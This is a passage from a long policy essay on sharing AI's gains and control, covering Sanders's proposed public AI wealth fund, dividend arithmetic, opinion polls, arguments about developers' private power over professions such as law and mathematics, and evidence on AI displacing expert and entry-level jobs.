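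A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose the members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and their representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit. The commissioners could not coordinate the conduct of competing companies, and would publish their votes every quarter. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

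The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on living standards more broadly, including health care and housing. Under American budget law, this authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to vote for the money. People would therefore have no automatic right to the dividend, which was supposed to be the advantage of owning shares. Tax-funded Social Security is more secure in this respect because it needs no annual vote.

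Alaska began saving part of its oil income in a permanent fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, despite a formula in state law. The bill's summary puts the fund at more than $89 billion, and 5 percent of that would be about $6,000 for each of roughly 740,000 Alaskans, but the legislature spends most of the available money on public services. The state constitution protects the savings themselves, so the fund has survived even though the dividend has been cut.

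### A thousand dollars beside a lost salary

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that each year is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the annual payment as monthly in its headline. Monthly payments of that size would use up the fund in less than two years.

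$1,030 is about two and a half days' pay for a reviewer who used to earn $100,000 a year. It covers 4 percent of her loss if she now earns $75,000, and 1 percent if she earns nothing. The fund would have to be worth $170 trillion, about 24 times the estimate, to pay everyone in the country $25,000 a year at the same payout rate.

If Congress instead spent the $350 billion only on people whom AI had displaced, as the bill would allow, it could pay 14 million of them $25,000 a year. A universal dividend treats the money as the return on a common inheritance of knowledge, while a targeted payment treats it as insurance and would give a displaced expert more than twenty times as much. Targeting would bring back the problem of deciding whom AI displaced, unless everyone who lost a job qualified.

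It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Fast-growing AI companies seldom pay much in dividends, and under the bill, payouts may not require the fund to sell shares. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, since private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI investment projected for the United States this year in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The commission could choose to sell shares instead, but the public's half would then shrink.

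Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Smaller stakes, by agreement

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. It would give every citizen a stake, including people "not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*), and could pay returns directly to citizens. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), the fund would hold shares in companies that use AI as well as in developers. This improves on Sanders's design because, in the law-firm example, the developer gets only $100,000 of the $600,000 in gains, and the firm or its clients get the rest. A fund could share in the deployers' part if they were listed companies, but it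 couldn't buy shares in a partnership like this one.

The amounts under discussion are small for each person. AI companies would donate the shares that start the fund, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake, though the talks were still very preliminary. Fortune put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so that stake would be worth about $42 billion. Paying out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give each American about $6.

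President Trump likes the idea of voluntary stakes. He spoke in June of "a partnership with the American public", and Axios' *Trump* (2026) said that stakes of 1 to 5 percent were under discussion. In 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and his administration has taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining and computing companies. But the administration had published no details of any AI stakes by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fortune reported that the administration would probably need approval from Congress to hold them.

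Vice President Vance told a podcast that he prefers "pre-distribution" to cash payments, which he thinks make the poor subservient to the rich. He wants ordinary people to have a seat at the bargaining table, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. This is close to Rawls's complaint about welfare-state capitalism. But a government holding of 5 percent would not give the reviewer that seat, because officials would hold the shares.

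Britain, by contrast, launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. The fund amounts to about £7 per person and pays no dividends to anyone. An older British plan would do more for newcomers. *Our Common Wealth* (Roberts and Lawrence 2018), published by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, proposed that a citizens' wealth fund pay £10,000 to every 25-year-old. The law graduate whom no firm hired would qualify, even though she has no claim on any employer.

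### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about Sanders's idea. According to Schena (2026), the question was whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69 percent supported the idea. Support was still 64 percent when people learned that Sanders backed it, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

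Polls that word the question differently find much less support. In Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), 23 percent of voters said a large federal stake in a private business was appropriate, and 56 percent disapproved. A CNBC poll in July 2026 also found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026). In another Verasight survey that month, people could choose more than one of seven AI policies. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, while 8.7 percent wanted governments to do nothing, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

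Many Americans seem to want a share of the money but dislike the government being an owner, and Sanders's plan involves both. That preference would favour a fund with no voting rights or a plain tax. But this reading of the polls is a guess, because they asked different people at different times.

### Taking half of the company, and half of every new share

Sanders's opponents call the tax a seizure of property. The argument over whether owners are entitled to what they have applies to any large tax, but this one would fall on whoever holds the shares on the day it takes effect. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 in November would lose half her stake, while an early investor who had already sold would keep the whole profit. Retirement savers would pay too, since eight large technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500 index by value.

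On paper, most Americans would still gain more than they lost. Each person's share of a $7 trillion fund would be about $20,600, so only people with more than about $41,000 in the taxed businesses would lose overall. A well-paid reviewer close to retirement might be one of them.

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality. The American constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. Dividing a tax on AI companies this way would be impractical. The bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, probably for this reason, but a court would have to decide whether it is really a tax on ownership.

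Critics also say that investment would fall. In theory, a one-time tax that comes without warning would not affect future investment, because it falls on money already spent. But few investors would believe that it would happen only once, and Sanders's bill does continue the tax by requiring a company that issues new shares, to investors or to its own staff, to give the Treasury an equal number.

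Take a company worth $100 billion, half of which the public already owns. It wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that will add V billion to its value. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they put in, and the Treasury will own half of everything. The existing private owners are left with

(100 + V)/2 − 10

The private owners had $50 billion before, so they gain only if V is more than 20, which means the data centre must be worth more than twice what it cost. If the company pays for it from profits or a loan, the public bears half the cost, and the private owners gain whenever V is more than 10. The rule would therefore do little harm to an established company with large profits but a great deal to a young one that raises its money by selling shares. Exempting shares sold for cash at the market price would solve the problem, but it would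 let the public's stake drift below half.

The $200 million threshold creates another problem, because a start-up with $190 million in AI sales would lose half its shares if its sales grew slightly. Meidner's method avoids both this problem and a sudden transfer of shares, since the public's stake would build up slowly out of profits, but displaced workers would receive almost nothing for years.

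Offshoring is a weaker objection to this bill than to most taxes on capital. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. But the bill would still treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if it kept its management and much of its business in the United States, unless it had substantial business in its new country. This makes the bill hard to escape by reincorporating on paper, though future founders could still start their companies in London or Singapore.

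### A regulator with shares

A government that owns part of a developer also buys from it, taxes it, investigates it and may have to prosecute it. DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that it can't do all this neutrally (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Axios pointed out that a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the administration a financial interest in whether to limit the release of a model. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that the companies want a fund as protection against government restrictions.

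The government already has such an interest, since it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. A 5 percent stake would raise its share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 cents, creating a much larger conflict of interest, although his commissioners would be instructed to put safety and workers ahead of returns. Reason argues that companies run this way will not stay profitable enough to fund the dividend. The two criticisms can't both be fully right about the same commission. If it pursues profit, it will regulate poorly, and if it doesn't, it will mostly avoid the conflict of interest but bring in less money.

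A public that owns a stake also has some reason to like high prices. If developers stopped competing and charged the law firm $700,000 instead of $300,000, the fund would earn more, and clients would pay for it. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordination when the same commission, with the same goals, votes in every boardroom. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a motive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids bailouts from the fund, but a later Congress could still pay for one out of taxes.

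Norway limits the conflict between owning companies and regulating them by having its fund invest only abroad and own no more than a tenth of any listed company, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates what it owns. Meade's version, in which the state collects income from its shares but doesn't vote them, would remove part of the conflict. But it would disappoint people who want public ownership for the sake of control, such as Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

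### Putting everything into AI

Sovereign wealth funds usually exist to reduce risk. Norway sells oil, which will run out, and buys small stakes in thousands of companies in many countries. Sanders's fund would hold only AI and robotics companies, at a time when American share prices are historically high. His office says the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if they lose value. The government would not lose any purchase money, since it pays nothing for the shares, but the fall would still hurt families that had come to rely on the dividend.

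Still, experts who could lose work to AI may want the risk of owning shares in AI companies. The shares should rise if AI replaces professionals on a large scale, when those professionals would need the money, and fall if AI disappoints and they keep their jobs. The holding would therefore work like insurance against losing their work. A diversified fund is safer but a worse hedge, since it would also own many of the businesses that AI harms.

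A stake in AI developers fails as a hedge against job losses if AI destroys jobs without making developers rich. This could happen if open models and fierce competition push the price of document review down to the cost of computing. In that case, a fund that also held shares in companies that use AI, as OpenAI suggests, would do somewhat better, and so would a tax on the whole economy.

### Owners in other countries

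The translator in Manila would get nothing from an American fund, even if American developers had trained their systems on her translations. If collective human knowledge justifies a public share, as Sanders argues, Filipinos should get one too, but his bill would pay only the people of the United States.

Shares cross borders more easily than taxes, however. The Philippines can buy an American developer's shares once they trade on a stock exchange, as Anthropic's now do. Norway's fund has more than $390,000 for each citizen, by Zuckerman's figures, and owns part of most large listed companies worldwide. A Norwegian translator who loses her work to an American system therefore has a better stake in AI through her government than most American translators do. A poorer country would have to find the money first. Buying $100 worth of shares for each of about 115 million Filipinos would cost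 $11.5 billion, and a 5 percent return would earn each of them $5 a year.

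## The view that control matters more than money

Meade's plan would pay everyone a dividend and leave the companies' managers in charge. People who care most about control object that this would be wrong however generous the dividend. Suppose that three developers' systems come to review most of the documents in American lawsuits, and that every displaced reviewer receives a full salary for life. One developer then adjusts its system to treat emails as confidential when their status is unclear. The next morning, lawyers in thousands of cases start handing over less evidence to the other side. No judge, bar association or legislature has approved the change, and the people whose cases it weakens may never hear of it. A few companies could gain similar control over how doctors diagnose patients or which scientific questions get attention.

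### Power that need not answer to you

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit calls this wrong domination in *Republicanism* (1997). One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of her interests or opinions, even if he never interferes. A slave with a kind master may live much as she likes, but she is still unfree, because she can do so only as long as he allows it. In Pettit's view, a law doesn't dominate people if they control those who make it.

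Pettit's critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a power hardly limits freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it. On this view, a developer's good record would be reassuring, but a company's managers, owners and finances change. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, for example, lasted only six years.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to firms in *Private Government* (2017). She thinks a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and that it is private when those who take the orders have no right to hold the rulers to account. Most American workplaces fit this description, since an employer can usually dismiss staff for almost any reason. Anderson rejects the standard reply that workers can quit, arguing that Mussolini was still a dictator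 even though Italians could emigrate. She accepts that firms need managers, but wants legal limits on their power and a voice for workers.

On this account, the law firm's partners already dominated the ten reviewers before AI arrived. The system makes things worse for the two who remain, because the partners can now threaten to do without them too. The developer gives the reviewers no orders, so Anderson's argument doesn't directly apply to it. Marciniak (2026) offers a better test in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. He says that a firm exercises "private governance" when its contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. The danger is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. Some of these four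 conditions may not apply to the law firm, but all of them apply to the litigant on the other side, who never chose the system.

### Two arguments from democracy

Furendal first argues that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. Voters can regulate developers, but they haven't given the developers' leaders a mandate, and Furendal thinks it isn't enough for the leaders' interests to happen to match the voters'. He draws on the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that whatever justifies democracy in the state must also justify it in businesses.

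Nozick rejected arguments of this kind because being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. Furendal's argument is most convincing where a private choice works like a public rule, as the standard for confidential emails does. It is weak for most of a developer's decisions, such as which office software to sell.

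Furendal's second argument is that concentrated wealth undermines democracy. Rich companies lobby for weaker rules. They can also constrain a government without lobbying, because officials who fear losing investment drop policies before anyone proposes them, or offer tax breaks to attract jobs. He thinks sharing out the money can't solve this problem, and regulation may not either, since a powerful enough company could undermine it. He considers this the most compelling case for collective ownership.

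A company that can defeat a safety rule could presumably also defeat a bill that takes half its shares, so the argument mainly supports acting before companies become that strong. Money and control are also less separate than in this argument, because a tax heavy enough to shrink the owners' fortunes would shrink their political influence too.

### How developers use their control

An AI developer can change its prices or cut a customer off. In November 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for a new version of its small Claude model as for the old one, explaining that the new model was more intelligent. In June 2025 it ended most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming software, had to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, so Anthropic had an understandable reason to stop supplying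 it, but the decision also disrupted Windsurf's customers, who had done nothing to deserve it.

Developers' terms also commonly forbid customers to use a system's output to build a competing model. Without this ban, the law firm could save five years of the system's judgements and train its own model on them, which would end its dependence. OpenAI's 2023 business terms made an exception for models that only sort or classify data, so the firm could have trained one for its own use but not sold it to other firms. A developer can object that a rival who copies its answers avoids the cost of the research behind them, which is much the same complaint that authors make about developers.

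Some customers also get the best systems earlier than others. OpenAI let Harvey, a legal software company in which its start-up fund had invested, use GPT-4 before the public release in March 2023. The London law firm Allen & Overy had been testing Harvey's software since November 2022, while most of its competitors had nothing similar. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers discloses in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that he has had early access to some OpenAI models, typically by a few days, and free use of its most expensive ones. By contrast, about 17 percent of the young mathematicians in a recent survey pay $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription,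 according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

People become more dependent on an AI system if they lose the skill to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, but they had become busier and the comparison wasn't randomised, so AI may explain only part of the fall.

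At the law firm, the two remaining reviewers can check the system because they spent years doing the work themselves. If the firm hires no juniors, nobody will have that experience when the two retire. The firm could compare the system with a rival's, but if both systems learned from similar material, they may make the same mistakes.

Defenders of private control reply that dissatisfied customers can switch, and that this disciplines a developer better than a vote would. Switching does help, since a firm with three good suppliers has much less to fear than a firm with one. But Marciniak points out that a customer adapts its data, security and staff skills to one supplier, and that apparently separate models may run on the same company's cloud. If changing suppliers would cost the law firm $150,000 and it plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $50,000 a year more than an equally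 good rival before the firm would save money by leaving. Switching also doesn't help if every developer's terms contain the same ban, and a litigant can't switch the system that the other side's lawyers use.

### What professions promise in return for self-rule

Lawyers and doctors have long held a similar power over their clients. Richard and Daniel Susskind, in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), describe a "grand bargain" in which society lets a profession run its own affairs and keep outsiders out. In return, its members must train properly, keep up standards and put clients' interests before their own. A developer whose system does legal work takes on only part of this:

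| Promise | Lawyers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Must usually earn a degree and pass an examination before they practise | Tests its own models, usually with no outside licence for legal work |
| Standards | A court or professional body can suspend them | Writes its own rules of use and can change them |
| Duty to the client | Must keep secrets and may not act for both sides | Promises confidentiality by contract, but can serve both sides |
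| Answering for mistakes | Clients can sue for negligence | Contract commonly caps damages, often at a year's fees |

The duties that the developer doesn't accept stay with the professionals who use its system. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and OpenAI paid nothing. When a professional uses its system, a developer can fairly say that it sells a tool and, like a scalpel maker, doesn't take on the professional's duties. That argument is much weaker when the developer sells legal advice directly to a tenant and no lawyer is involved.

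The tenant may still be glad to have it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that poor Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. Professional self-government has never given clients control, since lawyers answer mostly to other lawyers and have restricted who else may give legal advice. By Pettit's test, a client who can't judge the advice or afford a second opinion depends on the lawyer's goodwill.

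The best reply to the control view is that cheap AI advice gives people more control over their own lives than they lose to the developer. This is largely right about clients, such as a tenant who uses a cheap system to understand an eviction notice. But the United States has more than a million lawyers, and each one's bad habits harm only that lawyer's clients. A few systems that most people consult can give everyone the same bad advice on the same day. Access can be cheap without giving the developer sole power to set or correct the rules behind the advice.

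### The mathematicians' case

Pure mathematicians rarely sell their results, so their dispute with AI developers is mostly about control rather than money. In June 2026 Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) complained in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but none in the corporate decisions now shaping their subject. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Alper and colleagues explain that companies are interested in mathematics because a computer can check a formally written proof without human help. Developers can therefore set a model endless problems, grade its answers automatically and use the results to train general-purpose systems. They fear that researchers will drift towards questions that suit machines and away from those that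 experts consider deep.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed at once. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They grant that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. Companies that mass-produce answers and rush to announce them may skip that process. The medallists ask for no share of the profits,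 and conclude that the outcome will depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology".

One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months earlier. He now describes companies as racing to build autonomous AI regardless of its value to society, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

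More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but some prominent mathematicians refused. Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis. But he says that many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he didn't want to call their temperament wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, thinks it naive to expect companies to share mathematicians' aims. He adds that universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, so they can hardly blame machines for being good at producing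 them.

Doğan's second point is damaging because it implies that the profession was governing itself badly before any developer arrived. Nguyen's point is weaker than it looks. Cohn (2026) replies in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't just order the answers they need, because without understanding they can't work out what to ask. People can use a satellite receiver without asking new questions, but they can't do research that way. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of computer code. Computers confirmed every step before people had understood the proof.

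### Who signs the proof

Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on such work. In May 2026 the paper disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture about points in the plane listed only "OpenAI" as its author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the whole company had achieved the result. Anthropic then announced its own disproof with Claude as an author, according to a reader's comment on Computational Complexity. Most academic publishers don't allow AI programs to be authors, because a program can't take responsibility for a paper.

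The Leiden group also says that credit and responsibility belong to humans. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, by a member of the group, calls this a political position, not something that follows from the concept of an author. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they believe a system that produces a valid proof can deserve the credit.

Both rules have drawbacks. If a company signs, no particular person has to defend the paper at a seminar or correct it if it fails to cite earlier work. If only humans may sign, they must vouch for arguments they may not fully understand. Universities hire people based on the papers they sign, so whoever sets the rules of authorship also influences who gets hired.

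### What young mathematicians say

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, set out to survey their own department before writing it a letter about AI. The questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions responded. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9 percent said their odds of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that 9 percent said their odds had risen, and that 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, while 10 percent felt more motivated.

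About 55 percent of those who judged the tools disliked using them for research, yet more than 60 percent of users paid for subscriptions themselves. DeepTech attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind. Some respondents have stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague uses AI to finish it first. One described a visitor who heard about a group's open problem and came back with an AI-generated proof. These people subscribed by choice but still feel that someone else is setting the terms of their work.

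The results have limits. People chose whether to answer, so those who were upset may have been more likely to respond, and most respondents were in the United States. They reported a change in their own expectations, which isn't the same as leaving. MIT's researchers published on 29 October, but almost everyone had answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and everyone had answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Later events may have made them more pessimistic, or less so once they found new work to do.

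### Restrictions that protect the public

Some of a developer's control is welcome. If it blocks instructions for making a weapon, or holds back a model that could break into hospital networks, it may be doing what a good regulator would demand. People accept similar limits from pharmacists, but legislators and public agencies decide which drugs need a prescription, they give reasons, and a manufacturer can challenge them in court. A developer decides for itself which uses to ban, and the same contract can ban both making weapons and building rival models.

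In Pettit's account, a restriction dominates people if they can't contest it, not merely because it limits them. Developers could reduce the problem without dropping any safeguard by publishing their reasons, giving notice before they cut off an ordinary customer, and letting an independent body hear appeals. Suspected attackers wouldn't get notice, but a review afterwards would still catch mistakes.

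### Four ways to share control

The developer of an open model can't reprice, alter or withdraw the copies people already have. The law firm could keep one version for as long as it had computers to run it, and outside experts could test how it treats doubtful emails. Open licences can still carry conditions, such as the requirement in Meta's Llama licence that companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask permission. Published weights can't be recalled, and users can often strip out the safeguards, so openness suits a document-review model much better than one that is good at designing pathogens.

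A public model could give everyone an alternative to private companies' models. Furendal describes a "public option" that a government would provide at a fixed, reasonable price, and prizes for companies that make their models freely available. The Leiden group wants public computing and laboratories that are independent of industry. Cost is the obvious difficulty. By the estimates Furendal cites, training Google's original Transformer model cost about $900 in 2017, and training its Gemini Ultra cost about $190 million in 2023. However, a public model would only have to be good enough that customers could switch to it, even if private models were better. A state that ran the only model would be a worse master than several competing companies, and Pettit warns about domination by governments as well.

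A professional veto gives control to people who know the work. The mathematician Weinreich wants departments to adopt anti-AI rules, reserve posts for people who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such papers could cite results that relied on AI. The larger problem is that a department controls its own hiring but can't stop OpenAI from proving theorems. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes instead that departments judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. This would address Doğan's complaint and wouldn't require any company's consent.

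Lawyers and doctors could enforce a veto over AI because the law reserves some work for them, but a broad veto would leave a tenant who can't afford a lawyer without AI help. Lawyers and doctors have a stronger claim to decide how people check the systems. For example, they could require a person to read every document on which two systems disagree. Courts should have to approve such rules, because a profession might otherwise demand more checking than clients need.

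Furendal also suggests giving board seats to civil society groups or publicly run funds. Germany offers a model for employee seats, where staff elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. At an AI developer, this model would empower engineers but do little for translators. It would do more for displaced people at their own employers, where Spencer wants workers to gain a say over technology.

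Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects most of the company's directors, but judges, reviewers and mathematicians don't vote for the trustees. A few outside directors could be outvoted, but they would learn of decisions early. A director appointed by the courts might have heard about the change to confidential emails before it reached thousands of lawsuits. Directors normally have to keep company secrets, so the law would also have to let her warn the judges.

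## How much expert work has been displaced, and what losing it costs

The law firm that dismissed eight reviewers is an invented example, and American employment records suggest that such dismissals aren't yet common. The records show few experts losing their jobs to AI, but many young people failing to get a first job. This matters for who owes what, because severance pay doesn't help someone who was never hired.

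### How well AI does paid work

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test made from real work in 44 occupations, including law and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks that take an expert about seven hours. Other professionals then compared a model's answer with a person's, without knowing which was which. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the best systems matched or beat the person nearly half the time. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 did so 83 percent of the time, and developers have released stronger models since.

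OpenAI designed the test and sells the systems. Each task also comes with full instructions, whereas a reviewer often has to notice that a file is missing and ask a colleague for it. A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 whole projects that freelancers were paid to complete. The projects took about 29 hours on average, and many involve video, design or architecture. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. That score is too old to describe today's systems, but the gap between the two tests shows that a system can write good documents and still be unable to take over a project. Firms usually give self-contained tasks to their juniors, so juniors are likely to lose work first.

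The score on GDPval rose from nearly 50 percent to 83 percent in about six months, while an American lawyer trains for seven years. When AI improves this quickly, early warnings from developers become more valuable, and so does state support that doesn't depend on predicting which skill will lose its value next.

### Dismissals

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in a normal month, so companies blame AI for about three layoffs in every thousand.

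Goldman's count has no comparison group and depends on what companies choose to announce. Some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, others keep quiet, and small cuts, such as a law firm dismissing eight people, go unannounced. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, puts the October count at only about 1,200 and lists marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology as the fields under most pressure. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports that companies now mostly attribute cuts to market and economic conditions.

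Goldman also estimates that building data centres has created 319,000 construction jobs. That is more than the announced layoffs, but few graphic designers can become electricians, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

Payroll records also indicate that dismissals are not the main cause of displacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that since 2022 people of every age have left their jobs less often, both in occupations that AI affects heavily and in those it barely affects. They cite one exception, a study of California unemployment insurance claims in which Benjamin Hyman and other economists found suggestive evidence that employers lay off college graduates exposed to AI at higher rates.

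AI layoffs may increase in the next recession. Goldman's economists say that an "AI-driven layoff wave" hasn't arrived and expect larger effects after 2027 (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Joseph Briggs of Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That timing is bad for a duty that falls on employers, since severance would come due when firms have the least money and when it is hardest to tell whether AI or the recession caused a layoff. Employers could pay into a fund in good years, as the dockers' employers did. The state is better placed to pay during a recession because it can borrow.

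### Hiring that never happened

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and compared people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three.

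Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in jobs exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in less exposed jobs. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent in data to July 2025. The cause is that firms hire fewer young people, not that they dismiss more.

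Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers fell where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, but not where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice. If so, the law firm's experienced reviewers may be at less risk than the graduate who hoped to join them.

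The main weakness is that ADP's customers are not typical employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, where many experts work, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey.

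In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US extend the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. They find 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend predicts, as Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, but in the wider economy it hardly changed.

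The comparison here is only with a trend line, which predicted 33.4 million white-collar jobs, while actual employment is about 31.9 million. If growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole gap.

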